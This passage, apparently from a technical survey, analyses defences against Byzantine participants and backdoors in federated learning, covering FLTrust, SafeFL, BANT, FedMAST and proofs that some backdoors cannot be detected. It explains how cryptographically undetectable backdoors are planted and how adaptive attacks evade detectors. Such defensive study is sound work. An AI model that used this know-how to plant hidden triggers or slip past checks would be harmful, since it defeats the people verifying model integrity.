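This is the breakdown point. For B = 0 it is the familiar one half. For B = 1 it falls to a third and for B = 2 to a sixth, so among 100 participants a method could tolerate at most 33 or 16 attackers. Below the breakdown point, the loss must in the worst case exceed the minimum by at least

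(G² / 8μ) × f / (n − (2 + B²)f)

The next table gives this minimum error for 100 participants, in multiples of G²/8μ.

| Attackers | B = 0 | B = 1 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 4 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 3 | no limit |

The proof again uses two cases that look identical to the server. One group of f participants has a steep loss with its minimum at z, and another group of f has an equally steep loss with its minimum at 0. Everyone else has a nearly flat loss, also with its minimum at 0. The two cases differ only in which steep group is malicious. Because the flat losses barely change with the model, the honest steep group largely determines the best model. Above the breakdown point, the flat losses can be arbitrarily flat without violating the dissimilarity condition, and z can be arbitrarily far from 0.

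In an experiment on MNIST, ten honest participants each held images of a single digit, and between one and nine attackers reversed their gradients. Four aggregation rules, all combined with nearest neighbour mixing, consistently failed when more than a quarter of the participants were attackers. A breakdown point of a quarter would correspond to B² = 2. But Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that such combinations have a lower breakdown point than the best possible rule, so the failures may be partly due to the rules tested rather than a limit that applies to every rule.

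### The cost to honest minorities

A server that removes outliers anyway will sometimes remove honest participants. *Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence* (Pérez-Corral, Mestre and colleagues, 2026) shows how reliably this can happen. Its method feeds 128 shared examples to the global model and to each participant's model. Each unit in these models is either on or off for a given example, and two examples count as similar if they switch on nearly the same units. A participant's divergence measures how much its local training changed these similarities. Its outlier score is the distance between its divergence and the round's median, relative to how far participants typically are from that median.

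Pérez-Corral and colleagues ran tests with ten participants whose data differed moderately. They picked one participant at random and altered its images, for example by blurring them, rotating them or adding noise. On both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, this participant had clearly higher outlier scores than the others throughout training.

Nobody attacked in these experiments. The participant who stood out had followed the protocol and trained on its own data. A clinic with an old scanner might produce the same result, and if the clinic is going to use the finished model, the model needs to learn from blurry scans. Pérez-Corral and colleagues regard the detection as a success because such data may harm the shared model, and they suggest using the score to weight or filter updates. They give no false positive rate. In another of their tests, with very unevenly divided data and no altered pictures,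 some participants also deviated persistently from the rest.

Even inspecting the data may not settle who is honest. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) consider applications such as content moderation, where people sincerely disagree about which words are abusive. A participant with an agenda can hand over its whole dataset, prove that it calculated everything correctly and claim that its labels are sincere. Discarding its data as outliers may mean rejecting a minority's view, which Farhadkhani and colleagues say may be unethical.

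They also prove that restricting attackers to false data may not reduce the harm. Their theorem concerns personalised federated learning, in which each participant has its own model and a penalty keeps that model close to a shared one. It assumes convex losses and a system in which any participant with enough data ends up with the model it prefers. If an attacker could steer the shared model to some target by sending made-up gradients that converge, it can also get the shared model as close to that target as it likes just by choosing its dataset. To do this, the attacker works out which personal model would pull the shared one to the target, then labels a large number of examples so that training produces approximately that personal model.

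This is evidence against Avent and colleagues' suspicion that a defence built only for data poisoning might do better, at least in this setting. The theorem doesn't cover the neural networks on which Krum did well against data poisoning.

### FLTrust: a clean dataset on the server

The server can tell the two cases apart using information that doesn't come from the participants. In Wu and Shi's example, a trusted sample from all the honest participants' data would give an estimate near −a/7 or a/7, depending on which case is real. A trusted sample from one ordinary participant would give 0, which fits both cases equally well. Trusted data therefore has to cover the unusual participants too.

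FLTrust, which Cao, Fang and colleagues proposed in 2020, works roughly as follows:

1. The server obtains a small clean dataset that resembles the participants' data.
2. It trains on this dataset itself to produce a reference.
3. It compares each participant's result with the reference and accepts those that point broadly the same way.
4. It gives the participants trust scores and uses these as weights when it combines their updates.

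Suppose the reference update is (3, 1) and the server rejects any update whose dot product with it is negative. An attacker's update of (−3, −1) points the opposite way, so the server rejects it. The server also rejects (−1, 2) from an honest participant with unusual data, because the dot product is −3 + 2 = −1. But it accepts (1, −2) from an attacker, because the dot product is 3 − 2 = 1.

FLTrust did best against model poisoning in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. But it relies on clean data that should follow the same distribution as all the participants' data combined. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* calls this requirement unrealistic because participants never share their data. In that paper's tests without any attack, FLTrust wrongly flagged between 11% and 25% of participants, depending on the dataset.

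### SafeFL: synthetic reference data

The same paper proposes SafeFL, which needs no clean data because the server makes its own:

1. For the first 25 or 30 rounds, the server clusters the participants' models and averages only the largest cluster. It stores the resulting sequence of global models.
2. It creates 100 synthetic examples and adjusts them until training on them reproduces the stored sequence. Each time, it starts from one stored model, trains for 15 steps on the synthetic examples, and changes the examples so that the result moves closer to the model stored 15 rounds later.
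3. In later rounds, it measures each participant's loss on the synthetic examples, clusters these losses and keeps the largest cluster.

The table shows the share of participants that each method classified correctly on CIFAR-10. In the runs with an attack, 30% of participants were malicious. FLAME is an older defence that clusters the participants' models.

| Attack | FLAME | FLDetector | FLTrust | SafeFL |
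|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 65% | 82% | 100% |
| Untargeted poisoning | 78% | 96% | 85% | 100% |
| Backdoor, scaling attack | 84% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Backdoor split among attackers | 82% | 89% | 80% | 100% |
| Untargeted poisoning and split backdoor | 81% | 87% | 88% | 96% |

These figures need an independent check. A variant of SafeFL keeps only participants whose loss is at or below the median, so it should flag about half of them in every round. Yet the paper reports that this variant classified 94% of participants correctly on CIFAR-10 when nobody attacked. The false positive and false negative rates also seem to fit the accuracy figures only if the two columns are swapped.

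SafeFL assumes that honest models form the largest cluster in the early rounds. If an honest participant falls outside this cluster, the synthetic examples contain nothing from that participant's data, and its model may later have a high loss on them. In Wu and Shi's example, the largest cluster would be the eight participants who send 0, and SafeFL would exclude both outliers for differing from the majority, without distinguishing between them. The experiments hardly tested how SafeFL treats honest participants with unusual data, because on four of the five datasets participants came in groups with similar data. On CIFAR-10, for example, each group had about ten members.

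### BANT: weighting updates by their usefulness

Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Trial and Trust*, drop the requirement of an honest majority. In their method, BANT, the server keeps a small set of trial data and asks how much each update would improve the model on it:

1. The server applies each update to the current model separately and records how far the loss on the trial data falls. If the loss rises, it records zero.
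2. It divides each participant's figure by the total, so the shares add up to 1.
3. It blends this share with the participant's previous weight, because random variation can make an honest update look bad in a single round.
4. It adds up the weighted updates, leaving out any that would have raised the trial loss in this round.

Suppose the trial loss is 2.0. One honest update would lower it to 1.7, another would lower it to 1.9, and an attacker's would raise it to 2.5. The shares are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If all three participants started with a weight of 1/3 and the server averages each old weight with the new share, the new weights are 0.54, 0.29 and 0.17. The attacker keeps some of its earlier weight, but step 4 still excludes its update.

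Molodtsov and colleagues trained a network on electrocardiograms from five hospitals to recognise atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The trial data were only 100 records, from a public dataset outside these hospitals. The table reports the G-mean, which combines the share of sick patients and the share of healthy patients that the model classifies correctly. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that always gives the same answer.

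| Attack | Malicious hospitals | FLTrust | Centred clipping with bucketing | BANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| False labels | 3 of 5 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Small shifts (Baruch and colleagues) | 2 of 5 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Honest average, reversed and halved | 4 of 5 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.95 |

BANT's results with four malicious hospitals out of five are impressive, though the G-mean slightly overstates them. BANT's F1 score, which is more sensitive to false alarms when few patients are sick, fell from 0.83 without an attack to 0.68 in the last row. Molodtsov and colleagues attribute FLTrust's failure there to its reliance on an honest majority. That is hard to reconcile with how FLTrust works, because a good reference should lead the server to reject reversed updates however many there are. A poor reference could also explain the failure.

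BANT's guarantee requires only one honest participant, which can be the server, but it assumes that honest participants have similar data. Their gradients must stay close to the overall gradient, and the distance allowed at the best model remains in the error bound however long training lasts. A larger trial set reduces only the separate error from having few trial examples. The proof also assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. AutoBANT, a variant that chooses the weights by minimising the trial loss directly, has a guarantee without convexity but scored only 0.79 against false labels.

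The weight BANT gives a participant also depends on which records are in the trial data. A hospital that specialises in a rare heart condition may send updates that don't improve the model on 100 ordinary records, and BANT would then give it little or no weight. To be given weight, the hospital no longer has to resemble the majority, but the trial data must include patients like its own.

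## Backdoors: proofs of indistinguishability and the assumptions that detectors make

BANT weights an update by its effect on the server's trial data, but a backdoor takes effect on other inputs. If a trigger occurs in one picture in a million, a server that tests the model on 10,000 ordinary pictures has only a 1% chance of including one with the trigger, and the server could learn nothing from one wrong answer in 10,000.

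This makes backdoors the hardest case for the idea that an effective attack leaves a measurable difference. The server doesn't have the trigger, so its detector has to look for side effects of the backdoor, and the detector's designer needs some reason to expect them.

### Triggers and natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, question whether a trigger differs at all from the things a model is supposed to learn. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on these pictures is more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appears in a picture of something else, so the hat works as a trigger. But a dataset that nobody has tampered with could also contain cats in hats, with the same effect on the model.

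An attacker may not have to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a model trained on the original ImageNet predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes a CIFAR-10 model more likely to predict "deer". These features work like backdoors although nobody planted them. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that backdoor detection is ill-defined without assumptions about the data or the attack.

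*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that if there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than a coin toss. This holds even though the detector has more information than any real server, since it sees the whole training set and knows the exact distribution of clean examples. All it knows about the poisoned examples is that their distribution is far from the clean one in total variation distance, though the two may overlap.

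For example, suppose there are a million possible examples, all equally likely in clean data. The attacker secretly picks 100,000 of them at random and draws the whole training set from these. The total variation distance between the clean and poisoned distributions is 0.9, yet a training set of 100 examples looks much the same either way, because the detector doesn't know which examples the attacker picked. It can detect the attack only when examples repeat more often than they would in clean data. By Pichler and colleagues' bound, a detector needs at least about 400 training examples to get its error down to 10%. For 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images with 256 shades, the bound exceeds 10⁹⁴³ examples.

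The theorem covers the worst case, and real images are far from arbitrary collections of pixels. Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors can work in specific scenarios, but argue that such a detector must rely on assumptions about the attacker, whether or not its designers state them. They also object that almost all evaluations use only backdoored models, and so don't measure how often the detector flags a clean one.

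### The assumptions behind earlier detectors

Khaddaj and colleagues sort earlier defences by what they take for granted.

| Assumption | How defences use it | What violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples are separate in the network's representations | They remove outliers there, as the spectral test of Tran and colleagues does | An attack designed to keep the representations mixed |
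| The trigger has a certain size or shape | They search for a trigger of that kind | The hat |
| Poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones | They discard examples that don't help with the rest | Some attacks that leave the labels correct |
| Features that occur in many examples are enough for good accuracy | They combine models so that a few examples can't change the answer | Rare features that the model needs |

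The last assumption leads to the strongest kind of result, a certificate that no attack below a certain size can succeed. But real datasets contain many rare features that matter, so in practice these certificates cover only a small number of poisoned examples if the model is to stay accurate.

### The strongest-feature assumption

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues choose one tied to the success of the attack. They assume the trigger affects the model more strongly than any other feature that occurs in the same number of training examples.

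A feature here is anything that an example either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a red square. Its strength is the benefit of one more training example that has it:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the model's average margin on examples with the feature, after training on exactly k other examples that have it. The margin is the score the model gives the labelled class minus its highest score for any other class. A rare dog breed is a strong feature, because one more picture of it helps the model a lot with that breed, while grass is a weak feature.

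An effective backdoor must be strong for at least one value of k. Suppose the margin for the attacker's label on marked pictures is −6 with no poisoned images and 4 with 500 of them. The average strength is then 10/500 = 0.02 per image, so the strength must be at least 0.02 for some k. But the assumption is about one particular k, which depends on how the defender samples the data, and the margin may have stopped rising by that k.

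The method estimates the strength of all features at once, without knowing what they are:

1. The defender trains 100,000 models, each on a random half of the training data.
2. For each example, it fits a list of weights, one for every training example. The sum of the weights of the examples used in training should predict the model's margin on that example.
3. It searches for a group of examples that raise one another's margins much more than examples outside the group do.
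4. It removes the examples that turn up most often in such groups and trains a new model on the rest.

Step 3 works because a feature's strength is approximately the average weight of the examples that have it minus the average weight of those that don't, taken over the predictions for examples with the feature.

Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the best group of size p consists of exactly the p poisoned examples if the trigger is stronger than every rival by more than

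2pC√ε × n^(1/4)

where n is the size of the training set, ε bounds the squared error of the predictions in step 2 and C is a constant. For n = 50,000 and p = 750 this is about 22,000 × C√ε, so if strengths are a few hundredths, the predictions must be extremely accurate. The experiments show that estimated and true strength are closely related, which is a much weaker condition. The theorem also requires the defender to know p and find the best group, a problem with no known efficient solution. The practical method tries several sizes and improves random groups by swapping examples.

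They tested it on CIFAR-10 with eight attacks, five of which are in the table. The figures are accuracy on test pictures that all carry the trigger, so a high number means the backdoor fails. ISPL is the defence that assumes training on poisoned examples doesn't improve performance on clean ones.

| Labels of poisoned images | Share poisoned | No defence | Spectral test | ISPL | Strongest feature |
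|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 1.5% | 19.9% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| False | 5% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| Correct | 5% | 41.9% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Correct, simpler attack | 5% | 71.7% | 82.7% | 82.3% | 84.0% |
| Correct, simpler attack | 10% | 52.1% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The new method's advantage over ISPL is its consistency, since it stopped every attack. ISPL did slightly better in six of the eight cases, with higher ordinary accuracy, but it failed to stop the last attack in the table. An attacker can violate ISPL's assumption by leaving the labels correct, as that attack does.

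The method requires the 100,000 models, and the defender also removes 10% of the data, or 5,000 images, to get rid of as few as 750 poisoned ones. Ordinary accuracy fell by between 1.6 and 3.3 percentage points. A federated server couldn't use the method without the participants' examples.

### When the backdoor is not the strongest feature

If the attacker plants a feature weaker than a natural one, the best group in step 3 is the natural one, and the defender may remove the pictures of a rare dog breed and keep the backdoor. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that the stronger natural feature would itself be a more effective trigger, so a defence has no reason to single out the planted one. This is consistent with their view that the two are the same kind of thing, but it doesn't help a defender much, because the attacker's trigger can work without being the best one available. Deleting the dog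 pictures also removes something the model should learn, whereas deleting pictures with a planted red square does no harm.

A weaker feature requires more poisoned examples. In the example above, the margin has to rise by 10, which takes 500 images at 0.02 per image and 2,000 at 0.005. This resembles the earlier tradeoff between the number of attackers and the size of each one's deviation. An attacker with plenty of examples can use a weak feature and remain inconspicuous.

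Too many poisoned images can also hide a strong trigger. In the second attack in the table, the attacker poisoned about 2,500 images, so a random half of the data contained around 1,250. These were enough for the model to learn the trigger completely, so one more made almost no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. As a result, strength was a poor way to pick out the poisoned images, scoring only 60.9 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Khaddaj and colleagues raised the score to 99.3 by training on 30% of the data instead of half. But they noticed the problem because they knew which images were poisoned. A defender without that knowledge would have to try several fractions and couldn't tell which one worked.

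### Rare inputs and the hardness of checking a model

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) ask whether a model trained by federated learning can be free of backdoors, and whether anyone could check that it is.

Their first theorem links backdoors to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker changes slightly to make an unmodified model give a wrong answer. If such changes exist for a set of target inputs, then new weights exist in a single layer that make the model give those wrong answers on the *unchanged* inputs, while it treats all the ordinary data as before. The new weights have to meet two conditions:

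- For each target input, the layer's output must equal what it would have been for the slightly changed input.
- For each ordinary input, the layer's output must stay the same.

These are linear equations in the weights, and they have a solution if the layer's input vectors for all these examples are linearly independent. The weights then need to change by at most

ε × √(number of target inputs) / ρ

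where ε limits the size of the adversarial changes and ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of input vectors, which is small when some of them are nearly redundant. With ε = 0.1, 100 target inputs and ρ = 2, the change is at most 0.5. Because nearly all neural networks have adversarial examples, Wang and colleagues conclude that preventing backdoors is at least as hard as preventing adversarial examples, a problem nobody has solved.

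The independence condition is demanding because the layer's input must contain at least as many numbers as there are examples, which means at least 50,000 for 50,000 pictures. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that a participant could move the shared model to them or that the necessary updates would look ordinary.

Two further results concern the search for a backdoor in a finished model. Checking whether a network gives the correct answer on every possible input is NP-hard, so a method that did this efficiently for all networks would also lead to efficient methods for a large class of problems that have no known ones. The check remains NP-hard even if the defender can look up the correct answer to any input. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so many individual networks may still be easy to check.

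In the other result, Wang and colleagues construct a network whose wrong answers are confined to a tiny region of possible inputs. A search that starts at random and follows the network's gradients will almost certainly miss them. Such small regions are easy to define when inputs consist of many numbers. With 100 numbers, a region that spans half the range of each makes up less than one part in 10³⁰ of all possible inputs.

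Experiments on images and text support the emphasis on rare inputs. Backdoors worked best on inputs that hardly any honest participant held, because honest training on the same inputs with correct labels tends to erase the backdoor. Attackers who could only change their data mostly failed against Krum and Multi-Krum, in line with the later benchmark. Attackers who also controlled their training and kept the result close to the shared model got past all five defences tested.

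Krum succeeded against the simpler attackers, but it also excluded honest participants. In one experiment, the attacker mislabelled photographs of an airline's planes, while ten honest participants held correctly labelled photographs of the same airline's planes. Krum never used an update from any of the ten.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The discussion of total variation distance allowed for every possible test, however long it would take to run. Real testers have limited time, so *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one with an accuracy noticeably better than guessing.

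In the main example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can work out how to alter a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it.

The bank may have black-box or white-box access to the model. A black-box tester can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. A white-box tester sees the complete model, including its weights, and in this case also the training data. As *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out, white-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee, since a white-box tester can do everything a black-box tester can.

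Goldwasser and colleagues show how to use digital signatures to add a backdoor to any model and hide it from black-box testers. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. The company adds a procedure to the model that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the procedure overrides the model's answer. Otherwise the model behaves exactly as before. To find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, the bank would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography requires at least this assumption.

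A white-box tester might still notice the checking procedure, even though it couldn't trigger the backdoor. To fool this tester as well, Goldwasser and colleagues use a special kind of network with one hidden layer, known as random Fourier features. Each hidden unit computes

cos(2π(g·x + b))

where x is the input, and g and b are random numbers that training never changes. Training sets only the weights with which the model adds up the units. The sign of the sum is the answer, for example plus for approval and minus for rejection.

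The company trains the model as agreed, on the agreed data, but cheats when it draws the random numbers. It picks a secret vector k and chooses every g so that g·k is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to any input then reverses the sign of every unit, and therefore of the answer. For example, if g·x + b is 0.2, the unit's value is 0.31. If g·k is 3.5, adding k makes the sum 3.7, and the value becomes −0.31.

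Someone who knows k can expose the cheat immediately by computing g·k for every unit. Without k, the tester has to find a direction in which the random numbers bunch around regularly spaced values. Their mean and variance in that direction are almost exactly normal, so spectral tests fail. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an efficient test that works without k would solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be hard even for quantum computers. Their second construction, for networks with the more common ReLU units, relies on the difficulty of finding a faint sparse pattern in random data.

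Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that someone without the key to the first construction can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than the company's, so the backdoor, though undetectable, gives its owner no special power. Both constructions cover only networks with a single hidden layer and random weights from a known distribution, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that nobody had tested them on a real architecture. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to a broader class of networks, but its cryptographic tool is far too slow for practical use.

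### An attack that leaves the model's distribution almost unchanged

Bogdanov and colleagues construct a backdoor that is hidden even from a tester with unlimited computing power. It applies to deep networks whose first layer multiplies the input by a fixed random matrix, turning n numbers into m numbers, where m is smaller than n. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The trainer plants a secret vector z such that, for any input x, the model gives almost the same output for x and x + z. This could make the model treat a forbidden input as a harmless one.

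Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most √(m/n), or 0.1 for n = 10,000 and m = 100. The trainer's advantage over everyone else in finding such pairs of inputs grows like 2^(n/m), which is 2¹⁰⁰ in this example before much smaller corrections.

This is consistent with the earlier argument that models must differ by at least as much as the backdoor's success rate, because that argument applies when every model is tested with the same trigger. Here each backdoored model has its own trigger, which the trainer draws at random together with the matrix. Honest models also contain pairs of different inputs with nearly identical outputs, but no efficient algorithm can find them. The trainer gains knowledge about the model without noticeably changing the distribution it comes from. Claim 2, that an attack which changes the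 model must differ from honest work, is still true but doesn't cover this attack.

### Why the proofs don't transfer directly to one participant

In all these constructions, the attacker trains the whole model. In federated learning, the server normally chooses the architecture and the initial random numbers, and a participant can only propose changes. A participant therefore can't add a signature checker to a network with a fixed architecture, unless it somehow builds one from existing weights, and it can't choose the random numbers of a first layer that training never changes. A malicious server could do both, which is a threat to the participants.

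The testers also have different information. The bank receives one finished model, while a federated server receives many updates and can compare them with one another and with earlier ones. An update that introduces a backdoor might stand out even if the resulting model doesn't. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted by poisoning data would probably be detectable, because spectral defences work against some of them. However, their white-box tester has the training data and the honest training procedure, while a federated server doesn't have the data behind any update.

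In distributed learning too, a server that checks only the finished model can't rule out a backdoor, however many inputs it tries. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore suggest remedies that don't require detection. One is to add random noise to each input and average the model's answers, so that small changes to the input no longer matter. This works only if the server knows roughly how large the attacker's changes can be, and more noise makes the model less accurate. Another is to retrain the model a little, but they prove that an attacker who controls the architecture can make a network that gradient descent doesn't change at all.

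### FedMAST and the traces in updates

*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) takes the opposite position for federated learning. It argues that an attacker who hides one sign of a backdoor tends to create another, so a server should measure many properties at once. This is close to the weaker form of the parsimony argument, which predicts some signature but not which one.

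Their defence, FedMAST, computes 22 features of each update. These include its length, its direction relative to the others, the share of the change in each layer and the shape of the distribution of its numbers. It then applies four main tests:

- The round test compares the features with those of the other updates in the round.
- The pair test looks at four pairs of features that an attacker should find hard to disguise together. If both features in a pair are 2.5 units from the median, the combined score is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5.
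- The history test compares the update with updates that the server accepted in the past.
- The drift test uses six more features, which describe how evenly the singular values of each layer's update are spread. It averages them, with their signs, over a participant's appearances to expose small persistent shifts.

FedMAST thus combines a global criterion with a local one. It generally rejects an update that fails two of the first three tests, and failing the drift test is enough on its own. If the round as a whole looks suspicious, the server takes the coordinate-wise median of the accepted updates instead of their average.

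The main experiments simulated 100 participants with moderately different data, ten of whom took part in each of 200 rounds. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10. The server started with statistics from 50 attack-free rounds. The table gives the backdoor's success rate over the last 100 rounds and the errors over the whole run. Subramanian and colleagues designed the last attack, CovertLayers, against FedMAST.

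| Attack | Attackers per round | Backdoor success, best rival | Backdoor success, FedMAST | Malicious updates accepted | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain and Scale (stays close to the shared model) | 1 | 85.7% | 2.6% | 3.5% | 16.3% |
| Neurotoxin (uses parameters that honest training rarely changes) | 1 | 94.4% | 1.1% | 0% | 10.4% |
| BC-Layers (changes the layers most important to the backdoor) | 1 | 100% | 1.0% | 0% | 15.4% |
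| LGA (imitates honest directions layer by layer) | 3 | 94.7% | 1.6% | 7.7% | 23.8% |
| DBA (splits the trigger among attackers) | 4 | 89.5% | 0.9% | 0% | 4.2% |
| 3DFed (coordinates attackers and decoys) | 3 | 85.3% | 1.2% | 0% | 9.8% |
| CovertLayers (knows the defence) | 1 | 26.2% | 1.0% | 0% | 14.7% |

These results against the attacks are very good, and ordinary accuracy stayed around 94% to 96%. But for each of the first six attacks, the defence was compared with only one or two others, and none of them was FLTrust or FLDetector. Detection alone also doesn't explain the low success rates, since the server used the median in 56% to 100% of the attacked rounds.

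FedMAST is less impressive at identifying attackers. In the BC-Layers run it rejected the one attacker in every round, but also 1.4 of the nine honest participants on average, so most of the updates it rejected came from honest participants. It often wrongly rejected the same ones. Across the first six attacks, five participants accounted for a third of all wrongful rejections, and the server rejected 69% of their updates. In the LGA run, the five participants with the most rejections had a mix of labels much like everyone else's, so the cause isn't obvious. All these figures come from runs with an attack, and Pichler and colleagues criticise evaluating detectors this way.

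A clean history helps FedMAST but isn't required. In a test against the Constrain and Scale attack with no stored history, the backdoor worked about 20% of the time in the first two rounds, while the server was still collecting statistics. After that, the server rejected every malicious update.

### Attackers who know about FedMAST

CovertLayers starts from the BC-Layers attack. The attacker trains a few models of its own to estimate what honest updates look like. It then adds noise to the layers that don't carry the backdoor, adjusts the length of its update and turns the update slightly towards its estimate of the honest average. If these changes weaken the backdoor too much, the attacker partly reverses them. The attacker knows the server's detection method but can't see its thresholds, its records or the honest updates in that round.

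Each of FedMAST's first three tests flagged at least 99.8% of CovertLayers' updates. The same tests each flagged less than 2% of the updates from LGA, an attack that other researchers had designed without FedMAST in mind. Only the drift test exposed LGA, flagging 89% of its updates. In a separate comparison, removing the drift test raised the backdoor's success rate from 1.2% to 24.1%.

CovertLayers is therefore a poor stand-in for a determined attacker who knows the defence. Such an attacker could start from LGA and optimise it against the six drift features. Subramanian and colleagues say they have not yet tested attackers who optimise against the drift records, or attackers who keep returning under new identities. The backdoor's success rate also rose with more attackers, reaching 8.2% on average and 14.3% in the final round when five of the ten participants in each round used LGA.

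More varied honest data makes the server's task harder too. With LGA and more uneven data, FedMAST kept the backdoor's success rate at around 2% but rejected 24% to 29% of honest updates. In *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025) likewise find that attackers need fewer participants and are harder to identify when honest data is more diverse.

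### Whether the traces and the proofs conflict

The results of Subramanian and colleagues are compatible with all of these proofs. Pichler and colleagues rule out a detector that works for every kind of data and every attack. FedMAST assumes that identities are stable, that past updates were mostly honest, and that honest participants somewhat resemble one another. These assumptions let it detect attacks that a detector without assumptions could not.

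The cryptographic proofs are compatible with FedMAST for a different reason. They show that an attacker who trains the whole model can hide a backdoor in it. They would count against FedMAST only if someone showed how a single participant could plant such a backdoor through ordinary-looking updates to a model the server set up. None of these papers shows this or proves it impossible. FedMAST's success against seven attacks doesn't settle the question, because a single undetectable attack would refute a general claim.

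The general claim that "backdoors leave structural traces" is false if it means traces that distinguish attackers from honest participants. Suppose two participants hold the same pictures of cats in hats. One photographed the cats wearing hats, and the other pasted the hats on to plant a backdoor. If both follow the training procedure, their updates have the same distribution in every round, so no measurement of the updates can distinguish the two participants, just as no rule could identify which of Wu and Shi's two outliers was honest. FedMAST might reject both or accept both, depending on how common such pictures are among the other participants. The attacker's update does differ from the one the attacker would have sent without the hats, as claim 2 requires, but the server never receives that other update.
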